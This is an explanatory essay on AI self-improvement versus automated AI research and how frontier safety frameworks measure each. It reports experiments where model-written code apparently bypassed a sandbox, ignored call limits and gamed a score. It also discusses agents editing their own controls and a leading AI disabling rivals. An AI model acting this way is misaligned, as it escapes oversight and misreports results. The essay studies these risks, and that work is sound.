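# AI that improves itself and AI that automates AI research: two pictures in frontier safety frameworks

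## Three meanings of AI improving AI

AI self-improvement is the idea that AI can make AI more capable, with people doing a shrinking share of the work. The phrase covers processes that have little in common. For example, a program that writes software might run overnight with access to its own source code, build itself a better file editor, and by morning solve more test problems than it did the evening before. Or a company might run thousands of such programs at all hours to write code, launch experiments and sort results for teams of people. The company then builds its next model faster, even though none of the programs has altered itself.

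*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for working with files and running commands. In each of 80 rounds, the procedure picked an agent from a growing archive. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its own code. The procedure then tested the copy on coding tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. The best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. A control run in which the unmodified original agent did all the editing did worse, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents.

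Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic estimates from Slack messages and other work records that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without people.

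### What a model consists of

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The weights then normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions.

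*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) puts this in a compact form. An agent is a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. One step of self-improvement is

A(t+1) = IMPROVE(A(0), …, A(t); S(t)),

so that each new version comes out of the earlier versions together with S(t), which is whatever information bears on the update: test results, critiques, records of past attempts. In that work θ never changes, and only Σ carries an index for time. The same holds for the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Zhang and colleagues note that such an agent could in principle rewrite its own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this to future work because training costs so much computing. These systems, for all their names, are fixed models rewriting the software around them.

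Self-improvement is narrower than AI writing code, since an agent that repairs a web shop improves the shop and not itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts an agent as evolving only if the change lasts and alters how it handles later tasks. In some earlier systems, one agent designed other agents but stayed the same itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) places this stage between scaffolds designed by people and agents that modify themselves. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns et al., 2025), the agent doing the editing was also the agent being improved.

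### The work of AI research

Building a new model takes far more work than editing a scaffold. It involves coming up with an idea, writing the code to test it, running the experiment, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea).

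AI has moved into these jobs unevenly. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. AI has also advanced in experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison with people and older models is more informative than the number 52.

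Decisions are harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another set of moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in models' ability to choose goals.

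All of this work draws on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Compute limits how large a model a developer can train, how many experiments can run at once and how many agents can work on them. If a company suddenly doubles its research labour, the new researchers, human or artificial, may have to wait for the same chips.

### Productivity and the rate of progress

That queue is one reason faster researchers do not produce equally faster progress. Amdahl's law, a principle from computer design, describes the general case. If a share f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. For example, if a researcher spends half the week coding and coding becomes 8 times faster, the week's work goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the work would go only twice as fast. Anthropic has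 seen this effect in practice. Once Claude was producing much more code, human code reviewers became the bottleneck.

The number 8 comes from Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated the gain by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. He applied several standard economic models and found that a researcher's total output more than doubled in all of them. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and the result depends heavily on his assumption about code quality.

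Output per researcher is only an input to the rate of progress, which is how fast models' abilities rise over time. On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR published the best outside measurement of this rate so far. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Meanwhile, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

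The gap between 12 and 1.9 has more than one cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because they came from quick Slack polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company equally. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders also cannot retrace most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed much of the underlying evidence from the public version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that these redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

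How much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about 5 times. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the gain it then observed, which the Redwood post takes to mean about 40 times. With estimates this far apart, a productivity survey provides very little evidence about progress unless someone also justifies an estimate of how speed-ups in labour convert into progress.

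### One system, one company, one industry

A claim that AI is speeding up AI therefore needs a unit: the thing that is getting better or faster.

In single-model self-improvement, the unit is a single system. The test compares the system before and after a change it made to its own code, weights or training. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* is a limited example because only its scaffold changed.

AI improving AI can mean that AI automates research at one company, which shows up in how fast that company's models improve. METR's figure of 1.9 is a measurement of this kind, but it includes acceleration from all causes, not only AI. METR attributes a majority of the acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty.

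"AI improving AI" can also refer to faster progress across the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score that any developer's model has reached on a common index, and finds that this score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. This is poor evidence that AI is automating research across the industry, because Epoch AI notes that the speedup coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which people could have developed without AI's help.

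One developer's pace can change without a matching change in the industry's. A developer that lags behind its rivals could double its pace for a year without raising the industry's best score. The two can also differ because companies keep some models unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump; the acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes the unreleased models. Anyone can compute an industry-wide measure from published scores, but it reflects what companies have chosen to release.

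They are also connected by spillover, because a gain at one developer speeds up others through papers, products, imitation or staff who change jobs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in METR's report. He argues that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, and he also acknowledges a commercial reason. The roadmap argument holds only if what one company learns can speed up the others.

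### When a model helps to build its successor

A developer that uses its current model to help design, code and train the next one falls between the overnight program and the busy company, and fits both descriptions. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for the extreme form, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic describing the result as a chain in which each version of Claude builds the next.

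Journalists covering the same Anthropic announcement in September 2026 defined the term in two ways. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, uses it for a system that improves itself with little or no human help. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, uses it for a model that builds its successor. Neither definition is careless. If "Claude" names a product line, then Claude improves Claude. If it names one particular set of weights, those weights are exactly as capable after the successor's training as before, and a model has done work that the company's staff used to do.

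Producing descendants does not by itself settle which description is right, because the *Darwin Gödel Machine* produces them too. Each parent stays in the archive unaltered and produces a modified copy. The practical difference is that the modified copy runs on the same weights and needs an edit and a test, whereas a successor needs a new training process, with the compute, data and decisions that go into one.

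The loop through successors can also run with people involved. A better model speeds up research, faster research produces a better successor sooner, and that successor speeds up research again, even if people choose every goal along the way. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out is a separate question from whether people have handed over the last decision. The mathematician I. J. Good's idea from the 1960s of a machine that designs better machines does not separate the two.

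### Why the unit matters for safety rules

McCandlish says the rate of progress matters because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. Developers have tried to prepare for those risks with frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, levels of ability or effect at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework.

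OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system that reaches the "High" threshold in a category must have sufficient safeguards before release. At "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind covers the corresponding danger under "Machine Learning R&D", and Anthropic, in the version of its framework that METR compared, covers it under autonomous AI research and development. OpenAI's label emphasises the AI system more, while the other two emphasise the research process.

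A threshold determines what the developer has to measure. If it concerns what one model can do alone, testers can give the model research tasks and grade the results before release. If it concerns how fast a company is progressing, testing a model is not enough, and someone needs past benchmark scores, compute records and interviews with staff, which is roughly what METR asked Anthropic for. An industry-wide threshold would require such data from competitors who keep it secret from one another.

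Whether AI has crossed a framework's threshold can depend on whether the threshold measures full autonomy or the pace of progress. METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By the autumn, Anthropic had found no measured area of its research in which Claude worked with full autonomy, yet METR found that the company's models were improving at about twice the former rate, mainly with AI as an assistant. That progress would have reached or nearly reached a threshold set at a doubled pace without ever crossing one set at full autonomy.

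Do the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks check for a system that improves itself or for the automation of research, and what does each choice miss? Which choice is better supported by the evidence on where the speed-up comes from and whether the full feedback loop can run inside one company?

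## The case for watching a single system that improves itself

The idea of a machine that sets off its own improvement is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of Good often omit this condition, but Gizmodo's includes it.

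Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so his intelligence explosion could happen through a series of successors, without any machine altering itself. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That forecast's failure is a reason to distrust predictions of when an explosion will begin, but it has little bearing on what would happen once someone had built the machine.

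### From proofs to rates of return

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a design for one machine. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 built mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The program starts with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be an ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own starting code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which defines success. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

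u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the present state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step, t is the present step, T is the last one and E stands for the expected value. The proof searcher generates candidate replacements for the code and looks for a proof that switching to one of them now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds a proof, the machine switches immediately. The replacement can even do away with the original proof searcher.

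A Gödel machine that leaves its code as it is can keep searching for something better. A proof that switching wins therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, and Schmidhuber acknowledges a further limit. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. This rules out almost every improvement to software that works in the real world. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent but actually hinder it, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

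Around the same time Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the name "seed AI" for a system built to understand, modify and improve itself, with or without proofs. He described human culture as weak self-improvement, because each discovery makes the next one easier but the brains that make the discoveries stay essentially the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve whatever is making the improvements. He did not think an unintelligent program could improve itself this way. Human programmers would do nearly all the work in the early stages, and the AI's own changes would matter only once each improvement led to enough new ones to keep the process going.

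In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast this as a question about returns on investment: if an AI uses a gain in ability to improve itself further, how much more ability does it get back? He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a reactor. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that one improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an improvement worth 1 unit leads to another worth 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement is worth 117 times the original.

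How fast this happens depends on delays as well as on k. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. He had that much time because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k but no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the reactor only as an illustration and warns that AI need not resemble uranium.

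Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In a fizzle, k is below 1 because each gain in ability takes far more work than the last. In combustion, k is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up growth gradually within a world economy where no single system contributes much. In an explosion, k is well above 1 and the delays are short, so a single system can get far ahead of everyone else. He considers an explosion the most likely.

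The philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the question to a formula in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a team supplies 100 units of effort a month, and raising the system's score by one point takes 100 units. The score rises by one point a month. Later the system becomes useful enough to supply 900 units itself, bringing the total to 1,000. If a point still takes 100 units, the score now rises by ten points a month, and the rate keeps increasing as the system improves. If a point now takes 1,000 units, the score rises by one point a month, as before. If it takes 2,000 units, the score rises by only half a point a month, even though the system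 supplies most of the effort.

Under the formula, an explosion therefore happens only if the difficulty of improvement rises more slowly than the effort, and people who disagree about an explosion are disagreeing about that condition. Bostrom gives no unit for measuring intelligence, and the points in this example are invented. He calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it takes decades or centuries, a moderate one if it takes months or years, and a fast one if it takes minutes to days.

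### How one system could pull ahead

The argument starts from the claim that a designer can improve its own skill at designing AI. Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it kept producing smarter hominids, and the fossil record does not suggest that each step took ten times as long as the one before. A designer that can plan ought to do better. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because it rests mostly on one species, and Yudkowsky accepts that what was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. He also thinks the process could start with a less capable machine than I. J. Good required, such as one that was very good at computer science but still poor at persuading people.

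Software is also easier to expand and modify than a brain. People have built up science and technology for centuries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A program can run on more computers, and an edit to its code takes effect as soon as it restarts. Yudkowsky illustrates the value of short improvement cycles with two investments. One returns 100 times the original sum after a year. The other returns 1.001 times after an hour and, if reinvested every hour, grows about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to prefer changing its code, or renting extra computing power that is available immediately, to anything that requires a new chip factory.

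The next step in the argument is that a system working on itself needs no outside labour. As long as people have to review the code or choose the experiments, their part of the work limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. If the AI can do every part, f in that formula becomes 1 and the limit disappears. Doubling the system's research speed then doubles the speed of the labour that goes into improving it. Compute is a separate constraint, and Yudkowsky's case depends on the system finding large gains with the hardware it already has or can quickly obtain.

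If all this holds, a small lead can become a very large one. Yudkowsky imagines a rival project only seven days behind. A week hardly matters in ordinary competition, but if the leading system's abilities multiply many times over in that week, it may be able to restrict or shut down the rival before the rival reaches the same point. Bostrom calls a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage.

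This last step needs more than a high k. In Yudkowsky's most extreme version, there are few leading projects, and they keep their research secret. Their systems are so different that an improvement to one is useless to the others. The breakthrough comes from an idea that no other project has, and the winning AI can spread over more hardware and still act as one system with one set of goals. Each of these conditions matters if returns are moderate, but he notes that very high returns could produce a single winner even without some of them.

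People who hold this view worry that an average across a company can hide a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Yudkowsky expects most self-improving systems either to stall without outside help or to grow rapidly, with slow and steady progress only in a narrow range between the two. A developer that tracked only the speed of its research teams might see normal progress for a year and then a dramatic change within a week.

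Another concern is control. A reactor does not push out the rod that slows it down, but Yudkowsky points out that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to work around obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. Self-modification makes this more serious because a program may be able to edit the code that limits it. The person in charge of safety therefore has to know what the system can change and whether it can reach its own tests, permissions and off switch, which a graph of research output does not show.

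The concern about a decisive lead also affects who needs to know that a system is improving itself. Others can respond to one developer's mistake when rivals are close together, but if one system can gain a decisive lead within weeks, the rest of the world depends on what its developer notices and does during that time.

### What self-improving programs have done

For decades this argument had almost no experiments behind it. That changed when language models became able to write working code. In Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, the starting point is a short program called an improver. It gives a language model a piece of code and a scoring function, asks for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. In their notation,

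I(t) = I(t−1)( û, I(t−1), L ),

which means that the improver from the previous round, I(t−1), takes itself as the code to work on, with the help of the language model L. The score û is the average result that an improver achieves on a set of test problems. A better improver is thus one that makes other programs better.

The main test problem was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string had a label that depended on whether a hidden selection of its bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Its proposed improvements used known search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and extending the best ones. The researchers then tested an improver that had gone through four rounds on this puzzle on five other problems, without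 further changes. It beat the original improver on all five. Performance rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

The same procedure made performance worse, on average, with weaker models. Only 12% of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%, and performance with Mixtral, an openly available model, also declined. Whether the loop improved performance depended on the ability of the model inside it, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a threshold. But this is a very small case, since the threshold was for improving a page of code over a few rounds.

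Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also doubt that the improvers were better than ones written by experts. The loop could change the scaffold, but the weights, the scoring function and the test problems stayed fixed.

The experiment also provides a small, concrete example of the control problem. The improver's code contained a setting that confined new programs to a sandbox, a restricted environment. Of 10,000 improvements that GPT-4 wrote, 0.42% contained code that appeared to bypass the sandbox, and a written warning did not reduce the rate. The researchers found these cases by searching the code for two pieces of text, a method that cannot establish intent, and the model's comments gave reasons such as efficiency. Another failure is more informative. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits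 on the number of model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better, and the procedure selected them. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to keep violations that raise the score, even if the model doesn't want more resources.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the self-editing coding agent from 2025, worked at a larger scale. Besides its gains on SWE-bench, it improved from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the archive, in which each new agent had to build on the latest one, and it did worse. Some changes that helped little at first later proved useful to build on, and a system that keeps only its latest version loses them. The full version favored parents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive had some chance of being selected.

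The agent could rewrite its tools and its way of working, but not the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote all the modifications, also stayed the same. The design relies on the researchers' explicit assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. However, Zelikman and colleagues had already observed that an improver that does better on the test problems is not necessarily better at improving its own code.

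Several later systems address these weaknesses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a coding agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with an average score can then be a good parent if its descendants do well. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a software problem, so there is no separate phase of self-improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and reports performance gains across different domains.

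*Hyperagents* comes closer to Schmidhuber's machine than its predecessors do, because it lets the system change more of the process by which it improves itself. Like the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, it tries changes and tests the results, whereas Schmidhuber's machine must first prove that a change will help. None of these newer agents trains the language model it runs on.

Self-adapting language models (SEAL), a method that MIT researchers presented in 2025, lets a model help change its own weights. The model reads a new text or a few worked examples and writes training material from them, sometimes along with settings for the training. An ordinary training procedure then uses this material to update the weights. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that leads to better answers after the update, so it learns to write better material. This meets the definition of single-model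 self-improvement more fully than editing a scaffold does. But the gains were limited to particular facts and puzzles, and people still supplied the tasks, the reward and the training procedure. The researchers also found that later updates could damage what the model had learned from earlier ones, which is a serious problem if each round of improvement is supposed to build on the last.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a less direct case because it improves other programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs that are possible solutions to a problem. A language model makes altered copies of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the copies. This method has produced new mathematical constructions and works on any code that a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic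 Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code for computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips.

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, to speed up the kernels used to train Gemini. Kernels are the low-level routines that run on those chips. This is a loop of a kind, because a model finds a way to train its successors more cheaply. But finding a faster kernel doesn't change the model's own weights, and engineers decide whether to adopt the kernel and what to train with it. People also do a lot of work before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and adjusting the goals that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

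### From bounded gains to an open-ended loop

These experiments show that a program can improve the code that does the improving, and that the improved version can then do better work. An intelligence explosion requires much more, because the gains have to continue round after round without people supplying new material. The longest run covered here with published details lasted 80 rounds, and nothing in the results suggests that each round made the next one easier by a growing amount.

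Most of the systems are built around a fixed model, which makes them closer to what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement than to strong. The scaffold gets better, as human culture does, while the mind behind it stays the same. A better scaffold can help the same model find edits it would have missed, and the control experiment with the *Darwin Gödel Machine* supports this. But a given model can presumably find only so many useful edits to its tools. After that, further progress requires a better model, which for now means a training process that people design and run.

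The other bottleneck is scoring, because all of these systems need a quick, automatic way to tell whether a change has helped. This is easy for a puzzle with a known answer but hard for predicting whether a new training method will still work on a model a hundred times larger. Scores can also mislead. In an early version of their experiment, Zelikman and colleagues found a program that scored more than 1,000% accuracy because it returned its answers in a format that broke the calculation. People noticed that error because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but an error that raised the score from 60% to 65% might have gone unnoticed and affected every later round.

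Defenders of the single-system view have a good answer to part of this, because they never claimed that weak systems would take off. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that existing AIs stalled without outside help, as he would expect of systems below the threshold for self-sustaining improvement. Fermi's Chicago reactor had a similar threshold. As his team withdrew the control rod in steps, the neutron count rose and levelled off after each step until the last, when it kept climbing. Someone who had watched only the earlier steps could have concluded that it would always level off. A plateau in 2023 or 2025 is therefore poor evidence that a much more capable system would also reach one.

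But plateaus then cannot support the view either. If every result below the threshold looks the same, the case depends on an independent reason to think that the threshold exists and that systems are approaching it. Yudkowsky acknowledges how little anyone knows about this. He places the starting point somewhere between an improved version of today's automatic search methods and a machine that thinks like the mathematician John von Neumann, only faster and in many copies at once. He also puts the chance that any one new advance sets off an explosion at much less than 50%, but considers it far more likely that one of many advances eventually will.

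A more useful test would run the same self-improvement procedure with a series of increasingly capable models and count how many rounds pass before the gains stop. The threshold becomes more plausible if that number grows steadily with the model's ability, and less plausible if stronger models only start higher and level off just as quickly. Zelikman and colleagues provide a first data point of this kind in their comparison of GPT-4 with weaker models, in which GPT-4 did better. Economists use growth models to study a related question about whole research fields, where the answer depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

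Even a loop with k above 1 could leave people time to act. Yudkowsky's fast scenario requires improvements that take effect almost at once. Edits to a scaffold do, but a substantial change to the weights still takes a training run. The wait for that run slows a process that might otherwise move too fast for its operators to control, as the delayed neutrons did in Chicago. A capable system might discover a way to train with much less compute, or find that small updates to the weights are enough, and either would remove the main source of delay. In existing experiments, the only evidence for this is SEAL's narrow updates.

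The evidence for a decisive lead is weaker still. One of Yudkowsky's conditions was that improvements to one AI would not help others. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments, the new features also helped when the researchers moved them to other models and tasks. The economist Robin Hanson expects gains to spread among many projects, and Yudkowsky conceded some ground to him on this point because chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code. If useful changes spread this easily, a single system can stay far ahead only if its developer keeps them secret or the system improves too quickly for anyone to copy it.

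## The case for watching the automation of research work

AI can speed up AI progress by taking over some of the work of building AI, even if people still do the rest. This can happen long before any system can redesign itself, and perhaps without any system ever doing so. People who take this view want to know how much of the work AI does and how quickly the resulting models improve, some at a single company and others across the whole industry.

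### Research as a set of tasks

The most thorough defence of this view is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time. He concludes that they will automate and speed up all of AI research, because the parts that people still do are human tasks. In slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

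The argument depends mostly on the claim about every human task. Someone who thinks good judgement about research will resist automation for decades can reject that claim, and therefore the conclusion. Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought even narrow automation could help people build and test their ideas much faster, and he warned that looking only at full automation would distract from this.

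He also pointed out that the tasks are only loosely connected. A program that searches for better network architectures does not need to design chips or read its own code. Suppose a company has one tool that invents training algorithms and another that designs architectures, and neither can change itself. A better algorithm lets the company train a better architecture tool, which then designs a better architecture for the next version of the algorithm tool. This is recursive self-improvement through successors, and the loop includes the company that trains and replaces the tools.

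Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that do particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Together they could do whatever a single general AI could do, because one of the services would develop new ones.

Drexler argued against waiting for a self-improving agent because AI research would speed up before one existed. A system that can redesign itself can, by definition, build AI, and its developer would already have put earlier, weaker versions to work on ordinary development. Combining the skills needed to build AI in one agent would not make any of them simpler, and the developer would also have to make the agent tightly integrated and able to act alone. Drexler concluded that automated research could produce such an agent but does not require one.

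Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler compared his report with what had happened. Developers were using language models to generate training data for other models and to give feedback during reinforcement learning, much as he had described. But he had expected many specialised systems, and instead a single general model could translate, summarise and write code. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that one general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, and he now also thought that developers would probably build such agents.

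That correction matters for safety as well as design. Drexler's separate tools would have had separate faults. If a company instead runs thousands of copies of one model, as Anthropic does, the same fault can appear in the code, the experiments and the review of both.

### How far partial automation goes

Automating most of the work of building a model speeds up the whole project a great deal, but by less than it speeds up the automated part. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. A project that used to take a year now takes just under 15 weeks, and more than 10 of those weeks are spent on the work that AI has not sped up. In this example, no system has modified itself and people still do a fifth of the original work.

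Even if the automated 80% took no time, the work as a whole would go only 5 times faster unless the company also sped up the remaining 20%.

One way is to reorganise the team, since the figure of 3.6 assumes that people wait while the AI does its share. Suppose that eight people in a team of ten used to do the work that AI has taken over. If they join the other two and are just as good at the remaining work, that work can go 5 times faster while the AI does its own share. In practice, the eight may be engineers who are poor at choosing research directions, and ten people may not choose a direction any faster than two.

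### Why the change might be gradual

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even that would mean growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, compared with about 3% today. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a later online discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

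Christiano's main premise is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Many companies are trying to make useful AI, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as profitable. The worse version should therefore already be changing the world when the better one arrives.

In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied this to AI research. He expected AI to get steadily better at making further AI progress without human help. Suppose human researchers can double a model's abilities in one year. An early AI working alone might need twenty years for the same doubling, a later one five years, and a still later one only one year. AI takes over the research at about the point when it matches people's speed, so progress is about as fast then as it was under people, though it can speed up sharply afterwards. By the time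 AI could double a model's abilities in a week, it would already have taken over the research.

This argument depends on the intermediate stages lasting long enough for companies to use the models available then. If one model would need twenty years to do a piece of research and the next needs only a week, automation skips the stage at which AI and people are equally fast. Competition supports Christiano's argument because it gives companies good reason to release and use each improvement, but he still has to assume that improvements come in small enough steps.

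Christiano developed the point in 2022 in a reply to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, in which Soares and Bensinger defended the attention that they and Yudkowsky had given to the subject. He thought that k, Yudkowsky's measure of the return on each improvement, would pass 1 well before anything dramatic happened, because the returns might take years to arrive, as they do in ordinary industries. In that case, k above 1 doesn't mean that dramatic change is imminent, and a forecaster learns more from how fast AI is improving.

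Christiano also asked why AI should be so much better at AI research than at other work. Models learn to program from human code and use human tools, so he expected their programming to reach human level at about the same time as their other skills. He expected that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and his median guess was about $1 trillion. His view is easier to test than most in the debate, because he would be wrong about the order of events if research at the leading companies doubled in speed while AI contributed little elsewhere.

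### How gradual change can still be fast

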